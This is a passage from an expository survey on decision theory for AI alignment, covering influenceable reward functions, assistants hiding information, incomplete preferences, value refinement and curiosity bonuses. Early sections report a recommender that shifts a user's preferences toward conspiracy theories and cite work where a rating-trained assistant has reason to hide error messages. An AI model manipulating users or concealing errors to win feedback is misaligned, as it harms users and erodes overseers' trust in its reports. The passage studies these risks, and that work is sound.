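So far, the agent has mostly changed what it learns about a person's goal, but it may also be able to change the goal itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a person's reward function that can change from one moment to the next, partly because of what the agent does.

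In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, influencing him yields a positive total from the third step onward. Judging everything by his final preferences is worse, because it ignores his initial objection and makes showing him even one conspiracy theory look worthwhile.

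Scoring by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the same rule would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. The rule can also lead a machine to push people into lives they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A machine that scores by his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would score every later moment at −10.

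Another option, which is close to the counterfactual repair, is to use the preferences people would have had without the machine. This protects the original Bob but not Derek. He would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the machine still pushes him to become one. A counterfactual goal removes the machine's reason to influence what it learns, but the machine may still change the person while pursuing that goal.

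Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule lets a machine act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no machine. In Bob's case, this rule permits only doing nothing. Making the machine short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either, because some influence brings reward immediately, as when a misleading headline gets a click. Designers can't simply forbid all influence, since people use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change.

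### Hiding information to help

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) showed that a machine with exactly the same goal as a person can sometimes serve that goal better by hiding information from the person, even though this may look like steering the person's answers. By their definition, the machine interferes when it could have had the same effects on the world while giving the person a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense.

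If an assistant has no information that the person lacks, and the person responds optimally, the assistant never needs to interfere with what the person observes. Suppose the assistant installs software, which works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log of the installation, the person should not run the experiment, and gets 0. With a log, they can run it only when it will succeed, for an average of 0.5, so the assistant should turn logging on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that an assistant trained on people's ratings can have a reason to hide error messages to get better feedback.

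The situation changes when the assistant has private knowledge. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, and all it can do is remove items from the list. It should remove the versions that won't work. A person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list shows which versions are compatible. Someone who looks only at the removal will see a loss of information.

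Emmons and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Some games require the machine to take actions that hide information, but every game has a best pair of policies in which the machine's policy as a whole hides nothing it could have revealed without loss. This extends Good's result to two agents with a shared goal. If the machine can explain everything it knows, and the person has the time and ability to understand, the machine never needs to hide anything.

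The result assumes that the person also plays optimally, which may require an unnatural code. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built for ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics. Without deception, the person's choice can reveal which kind they prefer only if they have agreed in advance that, say, picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics". Most people will just pick the computer they like better. But if the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, that choice will reveal their preference. This gives the assistant useful information, but it misleads the person about what is on offer. The assistant doesn't need to do this if people can state their preferences directly.

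Information can also make a decision harder. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A person who reads the full manual learns which setting is better and by how much, while a person who reads a summary learns only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use the same model of human error as the off-switch game, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. With β = 1, a person who reads the summary treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it about 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. A person who reads the manual picks correctly almost every time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should show the summary, though the gain is small and depends on the error model being right.

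To see how these effects trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two parts. The person sees one part, and the assistant may see the other for some products. The assistant can hide products before the person chooses. When the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding more would have lost too much of the person's information. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, so the assistant made the choice itself.

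An assistant that overestimates how often people make mistakes will therefore hide too much, and people may not notice what is missing. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are withholding information and let users override that decision.

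## Acting when preferences are incomplete or still being worked out

A person may be unable to rank two options, may form a preference only when asked, or may later want something different. The usual methods for asking people what they want, or for deferring to them, assume that each person has a utility function for the agent to find. When that assumption fails, the agent has to work out what to use instead.

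### Options a person can't rank

A utility function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. The student found neither option better, but they weren't equal either, because a small improvement to one, such as a slightly greater contribution to the war, would not have settled the choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang argues that the student could have known exactly what each choice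 would lead to and still been unable to rank them. A minority of philosophers think there is always a ranking, even if the person doesn't know it. If they are right, utility uncertainty is still the right model.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) summarizes a method the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 for choosing when values conflict. The agent lists the values that matter, considers every way of weighting them, and keeps any act that is best under at least one weighting. If several acts remain, it uses further values to choose among them. Levi thought people might lack a single weighting because they haven't had time to reconcile their values or because no unique trade-off exists. London and Mohseni add that some ethical theories forbid the trade-off. Kantians, for example, hold that a person has dignity and therefore no price.

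Wang suggests building a machine with several scoring models that weight its objectives slightly differently, and having it treat a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Suppose one model scores a holiday in Lisbon at 6 and one in Barcelona at 5. A second model, which gives more weight to architecture, scores Lisbon at 5 and Barcelona at 6. If a discount adds 0.5 to Lisbon's score in both models, their rankings still differ, but if it adds 2, both models rank Lisbon first.

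Information no longer has a single value for such an agent. Suppose Barcelona's cathedral is equally likely to be open or closed, and the agent can call to find out. The first model scores Barcelona at 7 if the cathedral is open and 3 if it is closed, so the call is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 0.5. The second model scores it at 10 or 2, so the call is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 6 = 1.5. If calling lowers utility by 0.4, it is worthwhile under both models. If it lowers utility by 1, it is worthwhile only under the second, so deciding whether to call is also a hard choice. An agent with ordinary utility uncertainty would average the two models, but that assumes one of them is correct.

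Training data usually don't show this kind of conflict. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare answers for AI developers generally have to pick one and can't call the two incomparable. Adding that option would help only if people used it accurately, and Wang doubts that most could distinguish incomparable answers from equally good ones, or from ones they are unsure about.

Using several utility functions may not be enough either, because such models drop completeness but keep transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found that people's choices under uncertainty violated both.

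### Preferences that form or change along the way

Asking people about their preferences sometimes helps to create those preferences. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. An agent would therefore learn opposite rankings from these people depending on whether it asked for choices or prices.

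People also adapt how they value things to what they expect to do later. In experiments in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (2022), participants learned the values of items in separate groups. Those who expected to compare items from different groups learned values closer to a common scale than those who expected to choose only within a group. Participants learned these values in a laboratory task, so the result is little evidence about deeper commitments. But it suggests that an agent's questions could shape people's answers by changing which decisions they expect to make.

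A person may also become aware of new possibilities. The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed that this should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. For example, a doctor who thinks flu is twice as likely as a cold should still think so after learning of a third possible illness. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson added that a rational agent shouldn't expect new awareness to change its preferences in a particular way. An agent that does expect such a change should make it now.

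The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a harder problem in 2014, arguing that some experiences change what a person wants in ways they can't foresee. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Suppose someone now values having a child at 3 and not having one at 5, but as a parent would value them at 9 and 2. Staying childless has the higher utility under their present preferences, but having the child does under their later ones. Even a perfect forecast of both sets of utilities wouldn't settle which set should count.

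*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a change in a person's values from a change that comes from learning. An assistant can sometimes aim for what a person would want if they were better informed. But if their values have changed, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed. The assistant could average the two sets, but it would still need a reason for the weight it gives each one.

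### Splitting an act into finer acts

London and Mohseni study a more manageable case, in which a person hasn't yet thought through what an option involves. Value refinement means distinguishing one's options more finely and working out how much one values each. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and consider dividing it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several different acts, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both much better than cutting the orange in half.

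In the formal model, an agent notices two ways of carrying out an act A. These two versions, with utilities u₁ and u₂, replace A on its list of acts. Let q be the probability that the agent would have carried out the first version if it had chosen A without drawing the distinction. The agent doesn't know in advance what distinction it will find, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values of u₁, u₂ and q.

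These probabilities have to satisfy the *refinement reflection principle*:

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].

In other words, the agent's present valuation of A must equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking further. The theorem then says that if A is the agent's best act now and there is some chance that the two versions differ in value, costless refinement has a strictly positive expected value. The proof has three steps:

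1. After refining, the agent can choose the better version, so it gets at least the larger of u₁ and u₂.
2. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them. If the numbers differ and both have positive weight, it is strictly greater.
3. By the reflection principle, the weighted average has an expected value of U(A), which is the best the agent could do without refining.

Suppose the agent values a day in the city at 5. With probability 1/2, closer thought will distinguish two equally likely versions of the day, a museum visit worth 8 and a shopping trip worth 2. Otherwise, both versions will be worth 5. The agent's present valuation satisfies the principle, since the first case also averages 5 and 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 5 = 5. If the agent refines first, it can choose the museum when the values differ, so its expected value is 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 5 = 6.5. Refining is therefore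 worth 1.5, so the agent should do it if the effort lowers its utility by 1, but not by 2.

Good's theorem guarantees only that free information does no harm. In London and Mohseni's theorem, if the agent finds any difference between versions of its favorite act, it has a better option than before.

### Testing the theorem's conditions

The agent has to be able to choose between the finer versions. Suppose the act is a day at the beach, and the versions worth 8 and 2 are a sunny day and a rainy day. Noticing the difference doesn't let the agent pick the sunny day. A forecast might help, but it would be an ordinary observation and would have no value unless the agent had an alternative worth more than 2.

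The reflection principle also rules out an agent that expects its valuation to move in a known direction. Suppose the agent values an act at 5 but expects closer thought to reveal two equally likely versions worth 4 and 2. At its present valuation, refining the act looks like a loss of 1. Under the principle, it must immediately lower that valuation to 3, which makes refining worth 1. People who are habitually optimistic about their plans may not make this correction. Even an unbiased agent may need to make it after choosing the act with the highest of many rough estimates, since that estimate is likely to be too high.

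The guarantee covers only the agent's current favorite, which isn't always the best act to refine. Suppose the agent also has a second act, valued at 4, and closer thought is certain to split it into equally likely versions worth 10 and −2. Refining this act raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, a gain of 5, compared with 1.5 from refining the day in the city.

Much of the gain may come from finding options rather than from learning values. The agent with a day in the city would gain just as much if it had always known that it valued the museum at 8 and shopping at 2, but had not noticed that it could choose between them. Now suppose reflection would reveal only whether the day as a whole is worth 8 or 2, which are equally likely. Learning which has no value if the agent has no other act to choose. If it could stay at home for 4, learning which is worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 4 − 5 =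 1. The guarantee of a strictly positive gain therefore depends on the new options.

London and Mohseni also give a stopping rule for when refinement has a cost. If the expected gain from each refinement is smaller than the last and shrinks toward zero, the agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least its cost. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 and a cost of 0.5 each time, it should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 1.3.

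The rule can fail if the gains don't shrink, just as one-step estimates can fail for ordinary observations. Suppose the effort of making each distinction subtracts 1 from the agent's total, and the first distinction adds only 0.2 but makes possible a second that adds 3. The agent should make both, for a net gain of 1.2, but the rule would stop it before the first. The agent also has to estimate each gain before doing the thinking that would reveal it.

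London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that an agent should treat its utility function as provisional. This is good advice when thinking takes little time or computation. But an agent can also treat refinement as another act and choose it by its expected utility, so the result extends expected utility theory without replacing it.

### Dilemmas and conflicts

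Refining the options can sometimes resolve a dilemma without settling how to weigh the values involved. Suppose a person is deciding whether to give a friend bad news. Telling the friend scores 8 for honesty and 4 for compassion, while staying silent scores 2 and 6. If the weights add up to 1, telling is better only when honesty's weight is above 1/4, and the person may have no view on whether it is. On reflection, they distinguish two equally likely ways of telling. A blunt message scores 7 and 1, and a private conversation scores 9 and 7. The conversation scores highest on both values, so it is the right choice whatever the weights.

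London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive chance of finding such an act if the agent's beliefs allow for one. The theorem doesn't establish how large that chance is, and Sartre's student might think for a long time without finding a way to both stay at home and fight in the war.

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to bargaining. In the Nash bargaining solution, two people choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose the arborist and the baker each value the whole orange at 1 and can initially only divide it as a single item, so each gets half, worth 0.5. If the arborist turns out to care only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, separating the parts gives each the full value of 1. If each instead gives their favorite part a weight of 3/4, they each get 0.75. London and Mohseni find that the expected benefit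 grows as people's weights become less positively correlated, because similar tastes leave less to trade.

Under their theorem, both people gain in expectation if they start in symmetric positions and there is some chance that they weight the two parts differently. The proof assumes that when more agreements become possible, the Nash solution never gives either person less. That isn't true in general, as the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky pointed out in 1975.

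In the orange example, suppose the arborist cares only about the seeds, while the baker gives the seeds a weight of 0.8 and the rind 0.2. Each can use at most 60% of either part, and a part's value rises in proportion to the share received up to that limit. Half the orange is worth 0.5 to each of them. Once they can divide the parts separately, the Nash solution gives the baker all the rind but only 42.5% of the seeds. The baker's payoff falls to 0.8 × 0.425 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.46, while the arborist's rises to 0.575. If there is an even chance that the seeds and rind swap roles, the baker is still worse off either way. A slightly smoothed version of this example meets all the theorem's stated conditions, so the theorem needs a further assumption.

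Neither person can lose in expectation if the two parts are equally valuable overall and each person is equally likely to end up in either position. The product of the payoffs can't fall below its original 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and two positive numbers with a product of at least 0.25 must average at least 0.5.

London and Mohseni's other result about conflict concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player splits an act into two versions, which may change both players' payoffs. Suppose one version adds 1 to each player's payoff and the other subtracts 1 from each. The player will choose the first version over the second, and the game is no longer zero-sum. London and Mohseni prove that the expected total payoff rises above zero, assuming that the players settle on the equilibrium with the highest total.

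This result holds only if the changes in payoffs average zero, the two versions are interchangeable in advance, changes that help one player don't tend to hurt the other, and the players share the same beliefs about all this. It doesn't apply to games like chess and poker, whose rules keep them zero-sum. It also concerns only the players' total payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who does the refining will benefit.

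### Utilities without complete worlds

London and Mohseni use a version of decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "I spend the day in the city". The utility of a broad proposition is the average of the utilities of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can always draw another distinction, so it never needs a complete description of the world.

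Abram Demski recommends this framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function defined over complete physical descriptions of the universe. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles, and it would have to redefine that function whenever its theory of physics changed.

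Demski also objects to the requirement that a program be able to compute the utility of a whole world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program reading the history of the world day by day can output 10 once it finds a press, but if there is no press, it will search forever without reaching an answer. The agent can still make decisions using probabilities. If it thinks that waiting today leaves a 20% chance that it will never press the button, then waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while pressing it now is worth 10.

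In a review published below the essay, the reviewer agrees that tying utility to physics is a real problem but finds the proposed solution incomplete. The framework doesn't specify what language the propositions should use or how the agent should revise the propositions' utilities as it learns. The reviewer also doubts that designers need utility functions that no program can compute, and thinks another approach can solve the problem of tying utility to physics while keeping utility functions.

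Demski's argument counts against expecting a person to have a finished utility function covering every possible future. It is not an objection to calculating the value of information, because that calculation needs the expected utility of each act after each answer, which an agent can have without scoring complete worlds.

### Designing for values and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should stop treating preferences as the foundation of AI alignment. Preferences, they argue, come from people's reasons and values, and a bare ranking leaves those reasons out. They propose modeling a person's decision in three stages:

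1. **Evaluate.** The person judges each option separately on values such as honesty, comfort or fairness.
2. **Commensurate.** Where possible, they weigh these judgments against each other in a way that suits the situation. Some options may remain unranked.
3. **Decide.** They choose an act using whatever ranking results, even if it is incomplete.

Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom may be unable to weigh freedom against security. A single reward function would hide this because it always produces a ranking. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to make trade-offs in narrow tasks, such as shopping for groceries or planning a trip. A reward function can be a reasonable guide for such tasks, provided the machine doesn't apply it elsewhere.

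For more general assistants, they recommend following norms that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected could agree on. Wang objects that these norms can conflict just as personal values can. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, but there may be no exact exchange rate between the two. The objection seems right. Norms can rule out some acts and explain why others are acceptable, but the assistant may still face a hard choice among the rest.

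Wang describes three ways for a machine to handle a choice it has identified as hard. It can ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. A self-driving car can't stop to ask about every hard choice, and picking at random seems wrong when the stakes are high. Revising objectives would be closest to what people do, but it might lead the machine to adopt goals its designers didn't want. Wang doesn't recommend any one method for every case.

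### Whether incomplete preferences get completed

Some researchers think capable agents will end up with complete preferences, because gaps in their preferences make them miss opportunities. *Why Not Subagents?* makes this argument using the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if neither objects.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
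| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Treating these gaps as ties doesn't work, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both tie with anchovy, and so with each other.

Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and can swap it for anchovy, and start with anchovy the other half and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. This raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. When the two offers aren't equally common, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, so that they get anchovy as often as before. According to the essay, a system with this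 kind of gap in its preferences therefore has a reason to commit itself to a complete ranking.

In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the gain comes from planning ahead and doesn't require complete preferences. Thornley's "Caprice Rule" forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent can choose any of the remaining sequences. An agent that knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't end up with mushroom, but it can still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in other situations.

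One of the essay's authors answers that real agents often don't know which offers will come next. Thornley says such agents can use probabilities, as any planner does. An agent too short-sighted to notice a missed opportunity won't change its preferences because of it, although a designer or a training process might complete them in advance. Thornley concedes that an agent following the rule may be indifferent to having its preferences completed, which could be a problem for designers who want to keep them incomplete.

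Another commenter points out that the argument assumes repeated, reversible trades. John and David might agree to take turns choosing the pizza, but neither would trade his life for the other's. The pressure to complete one's preferences therefore seems strongest in routine choices, where people are usually already willing to make trade-offs. It is much weaker in rare, irreversible choices like the one Sartre's student faced.

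## Giving information a value of its own

The standard formula gives no value to non-instrumental information, which can't improve any later choice. Yet people often want such information, and they sometimes avoid information that would help them. A designer who wants an agent to respect these wishes, or to be curious itself, has to give information a value of its own.

### What people give up to know, or not to know

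In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett, Bode and colleagues tested whether 80 people would pay for information they couldn't use. In each round, a participant had a 50% chance of winning 20 cents. They chose between two sets of five cards, then watched the cards turn over while waiting for the result. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss, while in the other the colors meant nothing. Participants knew their choice couldn't change the result.

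The informative cards were free in a quarter of the rounds. In the rest they cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. Someone who cared only about money would never pay, so they would pick the informative cards in at most 25% of rounds. The 40 people in the first experiment picked them in 44%, giving up about 2.9% of their available winnings. Another 40 people, in an experiment that varied the speed of the cards, behaved similarly and slightly preferred to get the information faster.

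Participants might have found the meaningless cards dull. To keep them watching, the researchers sometimes put a white X in either set, and anyone who didn't respond to it lost $1. They also compared two models of the choices. In one, people try to maximize money but make random errors. The other adds a penalty for remaining uncertain, and it fitted 37 of the first 40 participants better. But we can't tell from the choices whether people dislike uncertainty or enjoy information, because a model with a bonus for information would predict the same behavior.

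People also avoid information, and some give up money to do so. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid their test results for one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for a type that most considered more serious. Investors check their accounts less often after the market falls. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, don't take the genetic test, although the result would help them decide whether to have children.

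Usefulness still has a large effect on whether people want information. In another study that Golman and colleagues review, 33% to 47% of people wanted to be tested for a condition when it had no treatment, but 80% to 93% did when a treatment existed.

Some apparent curiosity may be a judgment about usefulness. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, designed a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards. In their preliminary results, a model of people as imperfect maximizers who estimate what information is worth predicted behavior better than models of intrinsic curiosity. Estimated usefulness doesn't explain the card experiment, where people paid for information they couldn't use. Perhaps people estimate usefulness when they can and otherwise rely on a general liking for information. Bennett and colleagues suggest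 that such a liking could be beneficial in natural settings, where the value of information is often too hard to calculate.

### Counting knowledge as part of the outcome

A defender of utility-based design can reasonably answer this evidence by pointing out that, in Savage's framework, an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about what it knows, its knowledge is part of the outcome, and the utility function can assign value to it.

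The card experiment is easy to describe this way. Suppose a participant's utility is their winnings in cents, plus 2 if they learn the result early. They pay for the cards only when they win, so they should buy at a price of 3 cents, which lowers their expected winnings by 1.5 cents, and refuse at 5 cents, which lowers them by 2.5. This participant is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, even though they will pay for information that can't help them win.

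However, Good's theorem no longer applies, because its proof assumes that an agent can learn something and then choose any of its original acts with the same utility as before. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of a disease that is worth −10 untreated and −4 treated, while unnecessary treatment is worth −2. Without a test, they do best to skip treatment, for an expected utility of −1. With a free and accurate test, they can expect −0.4, so the test is worth 0.6. But if being certain of the disease adds dread worth −8, the test also brings an expected loss of 0.8, so they should refuse it even though it is free and would help them choose the right treatment. The agent can still calculate whether to get information, but it no longer has a guarantee that free information won't lower its expected utility.

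The designer also has far more to specify. If an agent might or might not know each of ten yes-or-no facts, every outcome divides into 1,024 versions, one for each combination of known and unknown facts. The designer needs even more versions if it matters when the agent learned each fact or how confident it is.

Another problem is that a utility function of this kind can fit any behavior. Suppose a participant pays 3 cents for the cards in one round and refuses them at 1 cent in the next. A utility function that values early knowledge in the first round but not in the second fits both choices. If nothing limits what counts as part of an outcome, no choice could show that an agent isn't maximizing expected utility. This matters more to an assessor inferring an agent's goals from its behavior than to a designer, who writes the utility function in advance. An agent that keeps opening files might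 need them for its task, or it might value knowing what is in them for its own sake.

Limits on the utility function make the theory testable again, but it can then fail the tests. Golman and colleagues discuss models in which a person's utility depends on their beliefs and bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases. These models imply that people should always avoid information they can't use, which explains the investors' behavior but not why people bought the cards.

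Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, argues that agents who value information should avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Psychologists have often treated this pattern as evidence against expected utility theory. Belavkin may be right, but the example shows how easily assigning a value to information can turn an apparent counterexample into support.

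### Preferences about when news arrives

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus found a more disciplined way to include a taste for information. Their 1978 paper, *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, models people who care when they learn the result of a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will receive a prize tomorrow. An ordinary expected utility maximizer doesn't mind whether the toss happens today or just before the payment, but a person with these preferences might.

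In a simple version of the model, let v be the expected utility of tomorrow's prize, given what the agent knows tonight. A curve W, which always rises with v, converts this into a value today. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, then

- tossing the coin today is worth ½ × W(1) + ½ × W(0)
- tossing it tomorrow is worth W(½).

If W(v) = v², which bends upward, the early toss is worth 0.5 and the late one 0.25, so the agent wants to know today. If W(v) is the square root of v, which bends downward, the early toss is worth 0.5 and the late one about 0.71, so the agent would rather wait. If W is a straight line, the agent doesn't care when it finds out. *Generalized stochastic differential utility and preference for information* describes how later work extended this link between the shape of W and when the agent prefers to get news to continuous time.

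This theory rules out some behavior because the same curve must apply to every gamble. An agent that wants early news about one prize must want early news about any other prize with the same odds and utilities. The curve also covers only the agent's own future payoffs, so it gives no value to knowing how a story ends. In return, the agent can still plan by working backward one step at a time, as Kreps and Porteus (1979) show in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*.

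Part of Good's theorem still holds too. Free information can't lower the agent's expected value if the curve never bends downward, but it can with a square-root curve. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and a free fact would let the agent choose an act worth 1 after good news and one worth 0.05 after bad news, raising its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.525. Learning the fact today is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × √0.05, or about 0.61, while not learning it is worth √0.5, or about 0.71.

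A taste for early news is also different from a dislike of risk. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) gives a formula for the strength of this taste, and that strength can be zero even for an agent that avoids risk.

Experiments haven't settled which curve suits people. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) finds no conclusive evidence that people generally prefer early or late news, and suggests that the preference depends on context. People may want to hear early about possible gains but put off hearing about serious losses. The paper also notes that these preferences can affect practical decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine. Replacement has a known cost now but resolves the uncertainty about engine failure sooner than keeping the old engine would. An assessor who ignored this could wrongly conclude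 that a manager expects a breakdown to do unusually high damage, when the manager dislikes waiting to learn whether the engine will fail.

### Adding a reward for information

Many designers of artificial agents add a direct reward for information, partly because planning through every possible observation takes too much computation.

The simplest curiosity bonus rewards surprise. If an agent gave an observation o a probability of p(o), its score for that step is

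reward + k × (−log₂ p(o)),

where k is the bonus per bit. An observation with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries three.

Other agents have no outside reward at all. In 2011, Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two versions. For a single observation, their formulas reduce to

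- entropy-seeking: −Σ p(o) × log₂ p(o)
- information-seeking: Σ w(m) × Σ m(o) × log₂ [m(o) / p(o)].

Here m is a possible model of the world, w(m) is the agent's probability for that model, m(o) is the probability the model gives to o, and p(o) is the average of m(o) over all models. The entropy-seeking agent maximizes its expected surprise, while the information-seeking agent maximizes how much it expects to learn about which model is true.

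In active inference, agents minimize a quantity called expected free energy. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) sets out the calculation, which amounts to maximizing

E[ln p*(o)] + expected information gain about the hidden state,

where p* gives higher probabilities to observations the agent prefers. The information term is known as epistemic value. As Wei shows, a designer can build p* from an ordinary reward function, with a parameter λ that controls how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. The agent then in effect maximizes reward + (1/λ) × information gain, so λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

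### Ten coin tosses or one weather report

A bonus for surprise can distract an agent from its task. Suppose the bettor in the horse race gets 0.1 for each bit of surprise. Watching ten tosses of a fair coin brings ten bits, worth 1. The weather report brings 0.25 from better bets and 0.1 for the one bit in the forecast, a total of 0.35. If the bettor has time for only one, it will watch the coin. The bonus for watching never shrinks, because each new toss is as surprising as the last.

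Orseau's original agent had this fault. It could treat noise as information and stare forever at a television tuned to static, as Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The design works only in deterministic worlds, where all surprise comes from not knowing which world the agent is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent have the same goal in such worlds.

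The solution is to reward the agent for learning about a lasting fact instead of for being surprised. The reward is the agent's total expected surprise minus the surprise it would still expect if it knew that fact. Suppose the lasting fact is whether a coin is fair or has heads on both sides, and the two are equally likely.

| What the agent watches | Expected surprise from the next toss | Expected information about the kind of coin |
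|---|---|---|
| A coin it knows is fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| A coin that is either fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| The same coin after it has landed tails | 1 bit | 0 |

Ten tosses of the uncertain coin carry about six bits of surprise on average but only 0.99 bits about what kind of coin it is. The agent can't learn more than one bit about this however long it watches, so a bonus of 0.1 per bit can never total more than 0.1. The bonus is always zero for the coin it knows is fair.

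In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it can't escape and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter point out that an ordinary reward-seeking agent generally doesn't learn about the actions it never takes, and so may never discover a better way to behave.

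This solution works only if the fact is lasting. In active inference, the hidden state might be which side of a coin is facing up under a cup. Each toss creates a new state, and each look reveals a full bit about it, so the agent could keep tossing and looking forever. *Scaling active inference* (2019) separates information about the current state from information about parameters, which describe how the world works. Only the parameter term protects the agent from this endless loop.

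### What a better bonus leaves unsolved

A designer still has to choose how much a bit is worth, and the mathematics doesn't give the right figure. A bonus of 1 per bit is worth a dollar if the designer counts rewards in dollars and a cent if in cents. Wei's result that active inference approximates the best plan assumes that practical gains outweigh any loss of information. If λ is too low, the agent may neglect its task to collect information. Bennett and colleagues doubt that any single value for information suits every environment. A high value helps when the agent knows little and gives up little by exploring, but does harm when exploring means giving up a lot.

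The bonus can do more harm when the agent plans better. Wei describes a newer version of active inference in which the agent accounts for how later observations will change its beliefs. Its plans already include the practical value of information, so the bonus counts some of that value twice. With a bonus of 1 per bit about the winner, the horse-race bettor would pay up to 0.44 for a report worth 0.25.

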